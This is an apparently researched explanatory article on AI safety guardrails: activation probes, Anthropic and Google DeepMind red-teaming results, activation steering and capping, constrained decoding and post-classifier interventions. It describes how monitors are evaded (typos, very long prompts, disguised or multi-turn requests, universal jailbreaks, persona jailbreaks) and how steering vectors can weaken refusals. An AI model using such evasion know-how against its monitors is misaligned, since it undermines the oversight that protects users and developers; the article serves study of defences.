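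A probe may also need only a few harmful examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results from training on very few of them alongside many harmless ones. But one of its test tasks was spam detection, which is easy for modern language models, and the paper cautions that success there doesn't guarantee success in detecting novel and complex misbehaviour.

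Other designs apply a little more computation to the same internal evidence. The verifier in *Run One, Get Two* runs extra trained layers on states that the assistant has already computed. *AERIC* (2026) tries to predict from those states whether a harmful continuation is coming, before the text shows signs of it. All of these methods tie the monitor to one model, so a developer who releases a new version has to train a new probe.

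Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, claims that probes are harder to fool than checks on text, because an attacker can craft an input to change the model's output but has much less control over its internal representations. The evidence for this is thin, because the red-teamers attacked complete systems, and their results don't show how well the probe would hold up alone. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors can disrupt probes even when the model still understands what the user wants. A typo strongly alters the activations at the affected token, and the effect fades over the tokens that follow. A typo can therefore disrupt a probe that relies on a single position if it falls there, but it should have less effect on a probe that combines many positions.

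### Turning token scores into a decision

A probe produces a score for every token, and a long reply contains thousands of tokens. If one stray score could stop the reply, false alarms would be frequent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Suppose the window covers four tokens with scores of −3, −2, 5 and −3. The third token alone would give a probability of 0.99 and almost certainly stop the reply, but the average of the four is −0.75, which gives a probability of about 0.32. If the reply is turning harmful, the next scores will be high too, and the average will soon rise.

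The best window in their tests was about 16 tokens, and both shorter and much longer ones let more attacks through. In live use they replace it with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average:

mₜ = α × zₜ + (1 − α) × mₜ₋₁

A sliding window has to keep the last 16 scores in memory for every conversation. The moving average keeps one number.

Averaging can miss harmful content that is very short. If three tokens score 5 and the other 13 in the window score −3, the average is −1.5, a probability of 0.18. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) argues that rules of this kind miss short harmful answers, and that benchmarks rarely reveal this because most of their harmful answers are long. Its own rule flags a reply if one token has a very high score or if two tokens in a row pass a lower threshold. The weakness probably matters less for weapons instructions, which have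 to be long to be useful, than for questions that a name or a "yes" could answer.

Training raises another difficulty, because each label describes a whole exchange. Take two replies that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns dangerous. The loss in the 2025 system would train a classifier to call that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the best it could do is settle on 50%. The team's solution was to give more weight to the positions with the highest scores:

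loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights add up to 1, and τ controls how much of the weight goes to high scores. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. With that setting, if an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of −4, −2 and 3, the third gets 99.2% of the weight.

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.07, because the probe scored the harmful part as harmful. A plain average over the three positions would give 2.06, penalising the probe for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the same three scores give a weighted loss of 3.03, compared with 1.06 for a plain average. A single confident false alarm therefore counts almost in full, which is appropriate because in use it would cut off everything after it.

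### What red-teaming found

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. The decision then rests on both:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined logit is 1.2, a probability of 0.77. The classifier alone would have given 0.27. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two because they tend to make different mistakes. On red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

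The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. It uses negligible compute itself, so the average is about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which matches the saving the paper reports. The average is also about 40 times lower than the single exchange classifier's. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% compute overhead if it guarded Claude Opus 4.

For each version, the researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

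| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

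Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions at half the detail.

The vulnerability rates fall from row to row, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The campaigns also differed. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants more help, and the classifiers guarded different versions of Claude. The drop in compute is far too large for these differences to explain, but the gain in robustness is only plausible.

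There is also direct evidence that a low rate can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paid participants had made 569,000 attempts without finding one that drew answers to every question in the detail an unguarded model gives. They report no results from such experts against the final system, so its clean record comes from the kind of testing that had missed jailbreaks in the cascade. A later section covers what makes a jailbreak more or less serious.

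The tests are also Anthropic's own. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but peer reviewers don't repeat thousands of hours of attacks. All eight questions concern weapons of mass destruction, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few ordinary users ask about anything close to it. A classifier for harassment or fraud would have to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones that are much more alike.

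The 0.05% refusal figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged, including any that were truly harmful, though Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Anthropic also calls it an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that earlier figure was an increase measured on 5,000 conversations and was too uncertain to rule out no change. When the team rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, which would make the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Refusals were already rare before the probe was added, and the probe mainly reduced the computation needed.

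### Why Google's probes failed on long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind on a harder subject. Its probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests closely resemble those for defensive security work and, to a lesser extent, everyday programming.

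Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several codebases. Saving the activations for text that long takes a lot of storage, so the team trained its probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. This difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the harmful requests in long prompts.

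The probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is 0.5 and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 400,000 tokens, the average is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. In its simplest form, its score is

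f = Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ) × (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, v determines the token's score and q determines its weight. This delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If ten suspicious tokens each get 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 60% of the total in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in one of 900,000. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks.

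The team's first alternative, MultiMax, drops the average and takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt. It uses several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up their maxima:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Harmless text can no longer dilute a high score, but a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to produce one by accident. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. MultiMax missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

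The design they selected for further tests lies between these extremes. It calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. Anthropic's system similarly averages over a short stretch and stops the reply as soon as one average is too high. Averaging over short stretches smooths away isolated spikes without diluting a sustained signal in a long text.

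| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| Highest windowed average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
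| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, and the selected probe had nearly the same error rates on long prompts after training only on short ones. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search independently produced designs that, like MultiMax, take a maximum over the prompt. Its best probe did about as well as the selected one, with no statistically significant difference.

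Shifts other than length also caused trouble. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, perhaps partly because the training data included only 41 such conversations. It also missed 42% of requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. No design in the study did well on every test, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

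### When to ask a larger model

A general language model prompted to look for cyberattacks works better on unfamiliar inputs than the selected probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many of the disguised requests. But it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run, and it flagged twice as many harmless questions about security.

Kramár and colleagues therefore built a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as harmful if it scores above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to Flash. Anthropic's cascade checks every suspicious exchange a second time, whereas this one can classify a clear case as harmless or harmful from the probe's score alone.

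The probe and Flash together had a lower weighted error rate than either alone, with false alarms on everyday prompts counted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This is possible because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, so sending Flash more prompts eventually raises the error rate. But the uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so a different test set could change the ranking of the methods.

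The size of the saving is also uncertain. The paper reports that the cascade cost about 2% as much as using Flash for everything, but it gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, the cascade would have cost about 8% or 3% as much, which would still be a large saving.

The two thresholds also limit what Flash can correct. If a disguised request gets a low score from the probe, the system treats it as harmless and never sends it to Flash, even if Flash would have classified it correctly.

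Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, and the team says its findings informed that work. The error rates above come from the team's test sets, not live traffic, and cover only prompts. The team left probes on the model's replies to future research, so the study doesn't measure how well a probe would catch an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

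## Changing the model's internal state or its choice of words

A probe only reads a model's activations, while steering changes them as the model writes in order to change the reply. Other methods leave the activations alone and restrict or reweight the tokens that the software can pick next. Guardrails that use either of these last two approaches can redirect an answer instead of stopping it.

### Adding a direction to the activations

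A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and the next layer works from the new total. Activation steering changes the model's behaviour by adding, removing or limiting a steering vector, a direction in activation space, at a chosen layer during generation.

The usual recipe starts from two contrasting sets of prompts. To find a direction for flattery, a researcher runs the model on prompts that make it flatter the user and on prompts that make it answer candidly. The researcher records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

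d = mean(flattering) − mean(candid)

v = d / |d|

Dividing by the length |d| gives v a length of 1, so it holds only a direction. While the model writes, the software replaces the activations h of each token:

h ← h + α × v

The coefficient α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model away from the trait. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), researchers most often choose α by trying a fixed set of values and keeping the one that produces the outputs rated highest by people or another model.

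Suppose a model had only two activations per token instead of thousands. If the flattering average is (4, 3) and the candid one is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). For a token with activations (2, 1), the projection, which measures how far it lies along the direction, is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding αv with α = −2 changes the activations to (0.8, −0.6) and reduces the projection to 0. The later layers use the changed activations, which alters the probability of every possible next word. The weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the software stops adding the vector.

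### Steering only when a detector fires

If the software adds a refusal vector to every conversation, the model will refuse requests for recipes as well as dangerous requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) therefore uses two vectors. While the model processes the prompt, the software compares the model's activations with a condition vector, which might represent a forbidden subject. If they match, the software adds the refusal vector at every later step. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

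The check covers only the prompt, so a reply that turns harmful halfway through can't trigger the steering. According to the paper, the method is also highly sensitive to its settings, and an imperfect refusal vector may produce refusals inconsistently even when the condition fires correctly.

Later designs adjust how much the software intervenes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several of them. AdaSteer varies the strength with the input, SafeSwitch uses a probe as the detector, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation that should leave harmless prompts almost unaffected. ALTSTEER combines a push towards refusal with a push towards a constructive alternative. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), if a classifier finds that the input concerns shutting the model down, the software tries up to five strengths and keeps the smallest one that changes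 the response enough.

Conditional steering leaves most harmless users unaffected, but the detector's false positives still alter the answers some of them get. Those answers come in the assistant's normal voice, with no notice that a guardrail has acted, so the operator can't rely on complaints to find the errors.

### Turning traits up and down

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which apply the same subtraction to character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait to extract its vector automatically. An operator can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or measure the projection to see whether the trait is growing stronger.

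A developer can also add the vector during fine-tuning, which is called preventative steering. If the training data would make the model more sycophantic, adding a sycophancy vector can limit the effect, because the vector already supplies that push and training builds less of the trait into the weights. The developer removes the vector afterwards. Preventative steering is a training method because it changes the weights before release, so only subtracting the vector during a conversation counts as a guardrail.

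Traits respond differently to steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), a trait that training already encourages, such as dependability, had little room to grow, while self-interest hardly appeared even at high steering coefficients. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that pushing a small model towards a trait such as altruism and pushing it away did not have equal and opposite effects, which suggests that altruism and its opposite may not lie on one line. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) concludes that a map is a better picture of how a model's traits work than a row of sliders.

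### Finding the Assistant's usual character

A model can play many characters, and training gives it a default one, the helpful Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates this default from the rest. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five system prompts for each, and wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
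2. Each model answered every question under every system prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
3. Another model removed the replies that didn't express the role well enough, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest.
4. They averaged the activations again for the same questions, but with a neutral system prompt or none.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default average. The result is the Assistant Axis.

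A separate analysis of the roles alone supports the result. It used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, and gave a similar direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Consultants and evaluators are near the Assistant end, and ghosts and bards are near the other.

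Steering also confirmed that the direction affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. When they steered it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose.

### Conversations that pull a model out of character

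Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each tested model stayed close to its usual character during coding and writing help. It moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though the simulated user didn't attempt a jailbreak. Shifts most often followed messages in which the user pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular author's voice or disclosed emotional vulnerability.

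In its summary of the work, Anthropic says such conversations make a model "steadily drift" from the Assistant. The measurements suggest that the latest message matters more than how far the model has already drifted. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. An ordinary request can therefore bring the model back. In one test, Qwen played a broker of insider-trading information and answered several unethical questions. After a series of requests for plain explanations, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused a question about fake passports in half of the reruns.

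Distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers only roughly. Lu and colleagues put a model into a role and then asked it harmful questions. The position of its first reply correlated moderately with how often it answered those questions harmfully (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon roles produced more harmful answers. An operator who blocked replies by distance alone would block a lot of harmless role-play.

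The finding that coding keeps a model in character may not hold for long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations after long coding sessions and found that some had substantially changed their tone and how they presented themselves. It measured the models' replies rather than their positions on the axis, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

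### A floor instead of a constant push

Constantly steering a model towards the Assistant makes it more resistant to jailbreaks, but it also alters replies that needed no correction. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to intervene less. Despite its name, it sets a minimum. The software leaves the activations alone if their projection on the axis is at least τ, and otherwise raises the projection to exactly τ:

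h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) is now the Assistant Axis and τ is 1. A token with activations (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is above τ, so the software leaves it unchanged. A token with activations (1, −1) has a projection of −0.2, which is below τ, so the software adds 1.2 × v. This gives (1.72, −0.04), which has a projection of 1. Constant steering with α = 1.2 would have changed both tokens' activations.

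To choose τ, the researchers collected the projections of 912,000 sample replies, some from the default Assistant and some from other characters. They tried four levels, and the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama) to get a useful effect.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Combined scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some individual scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues also replayed simulated conversations, including some with users in distress, and the capped models' replies were less harmful.

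Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. If capping removes 60% of those successes, between 26% and 35% of attempts still work. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so capping may work less well against new jailbreaks.

The effect on ordinary use is also uncertain. The average Assistant reply is at about the 25th percentile, close to the floor, so capping probably alters many replies that were fine. In the capability tests, these changes seemed to do little damage, but none of the tests measures creative writing. Requests for a specific voice were one cause of drift, so the effect of capping might be more noticeable to a novelist who wants a convincing villain than to a programmer.

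Users who write in other languages may also notice it more. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two independent English extractions. Languages with fewer web pages tended to have less similar axes, though Chinese, at 0.62, was well below other widely used languages. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's average default state fell below the floor set from English data. Capping would therefore alter typical behaviour in all of them, and most in the languages with the fewest web pages.

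The axis transfers between languages better than the threshold does. In jailbreak tests across nine languages, steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful assistance from 51% to 23%. At high strength, the English axis reduced harm about as much as each language's own axis did. An operator might therefore be able to use one axis for all languages and set a separate threshold for each. But Yoo and colleagues did not test capped replies, and they relied on machine translations that no person had checked.

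### Why the same push helps one prompt and not another

An average effect can hide failures. Suppose a steering vector raises the chance of a candid answer by 30 percentage points on 80 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The average gain is 20 points, even though steering makes a candid answer less likely on one prompt in five.

This kind of variation is common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors from 250 examples each and tested them on 500 others. On average, the vectors pushed answers in the intended direction, but the size and reliability of the effect varied widely between datasets and between prompts in the same dataset. Different ways of writing the training prompts gave similar results. If better examples don't help, the model may not represent the behaviour as a single direction.

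*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many of the failures to the direction of the push rather than its strength. A push in the wrong direction for a particular input can produce the opposite of the intended behaviour, and increasing the strength, α, then makes the error worse. Steering too many layers can also turn the text into nonsense. The paper proposes choosing the layers separately for each input and steering no more of them than necessary.

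A steering vector may make the writing worse even at a well-chosen strength. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, argue that intervening at every token interferes too much with generation. They train the vector's direction and strength together, then apply it to only a few tokens of the prompt.

Operators would often want to adjust more than one trait, for example to reduce flattery and increase caution about medical claims. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors in combinations of up to four. With more vectors in a combination, each trait showed less clearly and the text became less coherent. No way of combining the vectors avoided this trade-off.

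Most of this evidence comes from small open models in short chats. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single-turn chat, although more and more of these models work as agents that use tools over many steps. An operator who moves a steered model from chat to agent work has to recalibrate the steering.

### Changes to refusal that nobody asked for

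Refusal has a direction of its own in many models, and a vector for something else may partly overlap with it. If v and the refusal direction r both have length 1, steering by α changes the projection on r by

α × cos(v, r)

In the flattery example, v is (0.6, 0.8). If refusal lies along (0, 1), the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, and subtracting 2 × v lowers the refusal projection by 1.6. An operator who subtracts v to reduce flattery therefore also makes the model refuse less. If the cosine were negative, the same subtraction would make the model refuse more.

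*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found such overlaps in practice, along with consistent changes in how often attacks succeeded. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examined vectors with harmless purposes and traced part of the damage to the first few words of a reply, which largely determine whether the model will refuse. A vector that makes a cooperative opening more likely can keep the model from refusing. The paper also found that steering moved the internal representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones.

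The side effect doesn't always reduce safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encourages either hallucination or sycophancy, with and without preventative steering. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench:

| Model | Trait in the training data | Harmful compliance without steering | With the strongest steering | Trait score with the strongest steering |
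|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Without steering, the trait scores ranged from 89% to 100%. The hallucination vector therefore affected harmful compliance much more than it affected hallucination. This is probably because the hallucination data itself had made the model less likely to refuse, and the vector captured part of that change along with the trait.

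A different choice of benchmark could have led to a different conclusion. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on sycophancy data, compliance on HarmBench ended at its starting level, but compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points as the researchers varied the steering strength, so a developer who checked only those scores would have seen nothing unusual. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences, such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, could be noise.

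### Steering compared with prompts and training

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors during generation in models without the extra training. Trait scores fell below 6% on every model, and the text usually stayed coherent, though Llama's coherence dropped to 40% under the strongest steering against hallucination. Preventative steering kept the text coherent but removed less of the trait. The comparison isn't fair, because the models without extra training started with trait scores of only 4% to 34%, while preventative steering had to work against training data that encouraged the trait.

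A developer can also train the steering vector itself instead of subtracting averages. Bao and colleagues report that trained vectors are more effective, though they take more work to produce. More elaborate ways of finding a direction don't necessarily help. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark cited in *DIAL* (2026), even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many separate features.

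Prompting is the easiest alternative. *Persona Vectors in Games* found that prompts shift a model's activations along the persona vectors, so a sentence in the system prompt and a steering vector may have similar effects inside the model. The prompt can lose influence as a conversation grows, but the software can add the vector again at every token.

But an operator can also repeat a prompt. *ContextEcho* inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens into long coding sessions, and this largely restored the assistant's usual tone in all 23 models. For rules about format, it did no better than a placebo text of the same structure. A business that rents a model over the internet can use a reminder like this but can't steer the activations. This evidence suggests that it loses little if it only wants to control tone.

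Steering has an advantage over a system prompt when the user is working against the instruction, because a user can persuade the model to ignore a prompt, whereas no message can push a capped projection below its floor. However, the cap constrains only one number at a few layers, so the model can still write something harmful while its projection is above the floor. Some jailbreaks still succeed with capping in place.

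### Restricting the next token

Constrained decoding gives a firmer guarantee, because it acts on the text itself. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the rules allow and sets the probability of all others to zero. With m(x) equal to 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

P′(x) = m(x) × P(x) / Σ m(y) × P(y)

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary.

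Suppose an assistant has to label a customer's complaint as "low" or "high" priority. The model gives "low" a probability of 0.10 and "high" 0.06, and spreads the other 0.84 over different tokens, many of which would begin a sentence explaining that it can't tell. Masking those tokens raises the probability of "low" to 0.10 / 0.16, or 62.5%, and "high" to 37.5%. The label will have the right form, but it won't show the model's uncertainty. The developer can prevent this by allowing a third answer, "unknown".

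OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) applies the method to JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. The developer supplies a schema that lists the required fields and each field's type of value. OpenAI converts the schema into a grammar, which determines the valid tokens at each step. For example, after an opening brace and the first letters of a field's name, another opening brace is no longer valid. On the company's test of complicated schemas, a model trained to follow them succeeded 93% of the time, and adding masking raised this to 100%.

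The 100% figure has exceptions. A reply that reaches its length limit may stop before the closing brace, and OpenAI still lets the model refuse an unsafe request, marking the refusal with a separate signal that the developer's program can detect. The guarantee also covers only the types of rule that the software supports, and OpenAI supports only a subset of the schema language. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025) compares such systems on 10,000 real schemas, and coverage of different rules is one of its three measures.

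Most importantly, output that fits the required format can still be false. OpenAI warns that a model may get a step of an equation wrong even when its output matches the schema. A format improves safety most when it leaves no room for free text. If an assistant can only choose among 50 approved answers, no jailbreak can make it write instructions for a weapon, though it may still choose the wrong answer. Adding an open comment field removes that protection.

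Masking individual words is much weaker, because it blocks strings of letters and harm depends on the meaning of the whole text. If an operator bans "bomb", the model can still use a synonym, a misspelling or another language. The ban also stops it from properly answering a history question that calls for the word.

Guided decoding tries to take meaning into account by reweighting candidate continuations according to a safety score s(x), for instance from a guard model:

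P′(x) ∝ P(x) × e^(β × s(x))

The symbol ∝ means the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and β controls how much the safety score counts. Suppose the model gives a risky continuation, with a safety score of 0.2, a probability of 0.8, and a careful one, with a safety score of 0.9, a probability of 0.2. With β = 3, the careful continuation's probability rises from 20% to about 67%.

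The risky option keeps the other 33%, because reweighting makes it less probable without ruling it out. A larger β would reduce that share but also increase the effect of the scorer's mistakes. Like a classifier that monitors a reply in progress, the scorer has to judge unfinished text. The operator can instead have the model write several complete replies and pick the safest, which gives the scorer the full text but multiplies the computation needed.

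### Methods in public products

Enforced formats are in everyday use, and OpenAI has offered them to developers since August 2024. According to tianpan.co's *Structured Outputs and Constrained Decoding* (2026), Anthropic followed in late 2025, and every major provider now offers them. Developers use them mainly to keep programs from breaking, and any safety benefit depends on the developer's schema. No major provider appears to have documented reweighting by a safety score as part of a public assistant.

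Developers who run open models can steer them with existing tools. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, a library that lets developers inspect and change a model's internal operations. IBM gives the example of a bank whose assistant occasionally names a rival's product. IBM says several businesses use the library, including the startup KRNEL, but it gives no measurements of how reliably the library corrects such behavior.

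Activation capping is still at the research stage. Anthropic offers a public demonstration that lets people compare a capped model with an ordinary one, but Lu and colleagues list production use among the open challenges. They did not test any leading commercial model or any model with reasoning switched on.

The clearest sign of steering in a large commercial assistant comes from Claude Fable 5, but it is ambiguous. In June 2026, a passage in its system card caused anger over how the model would handle requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to design the hardware that trains them. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes the card as saying that safeguards would limit Fable's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains a small set of added or selected weights. The wording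 doesn't establish which method Anthropic used. Understanding AI wrote that the company "was planning" to degrade the answers, so it isn't certain that any user received a steered one.

Users could not see this safeguard, so a researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it or the model had made an ordinary mistake. Anthropic replaced the safeguard within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in the newsletter thezvi.

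## What happens after a classifier fires

A programmer pastes in code and asks why it crashes when it reads a file of passwords, and a cybersecurity classifier flags the message. The operator's software could then refuse to answer, send the question to a weaker model, add a warning that only the assistant sees, or give the normal answer and queue the account for human review. For a harmless user, the consequences of the same classifier score can range from nothing to the loss of the account.

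The choice also affects what a prober can learn. A prober is someone who sends test messages to find out where a classifier draws the line. The main interventions compare as follows:

| Intervention | What the user sees | What a false positive costs | What a prober learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message instead of an answer | The answer | That this input set off the classifier |
| Cutting off a streamed reply | The start of an answer, then a stop | The rest of the answer | Roughly which part of the reply set it off |
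| Fallback to a weaker model | A less capable answer, usually with a notice | The difference in quality | As much as from a refusal, if there is a notice |
| Safety routing to a more careful model | An answer in a different manner, sometimes without a notice | An unwanted change of tone or ability | Little, unless something identifies the model |
| Reminder inserted into the context | A reply that may be more guarded | Needless caution | Little |
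| Notice beside the reply | The normal reply and a message | A distraction, or an insult | That the classifier fired, though it blocked nothing |
| Silently lowering quality | A worse answer that looks normal | Wasted work and wrong conclusions | Almost nothing from a single answer |
| Later action on the account | A warning, restriction or ban | Some or all of the service | Little about which message caused it |

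An intervention that does more harm to harmless users needs a higher threshold. Under the earlier rule, c / (c + L), the threshold was 1% when the loss L was 99 times c, the harm from blocking a harmless message. If a ban is 50 times as bad for a harmless user as a blocked message, and L stays the same, the threshold rises to about 34%. An operator can therefore attach several interventions to one classifier, each with its own threshold.

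### Refusals, interrupted replies and fallbacks

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. In the API, which developers use to build their own products, Anthropic instead blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal. The developer can retry with another model or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically.

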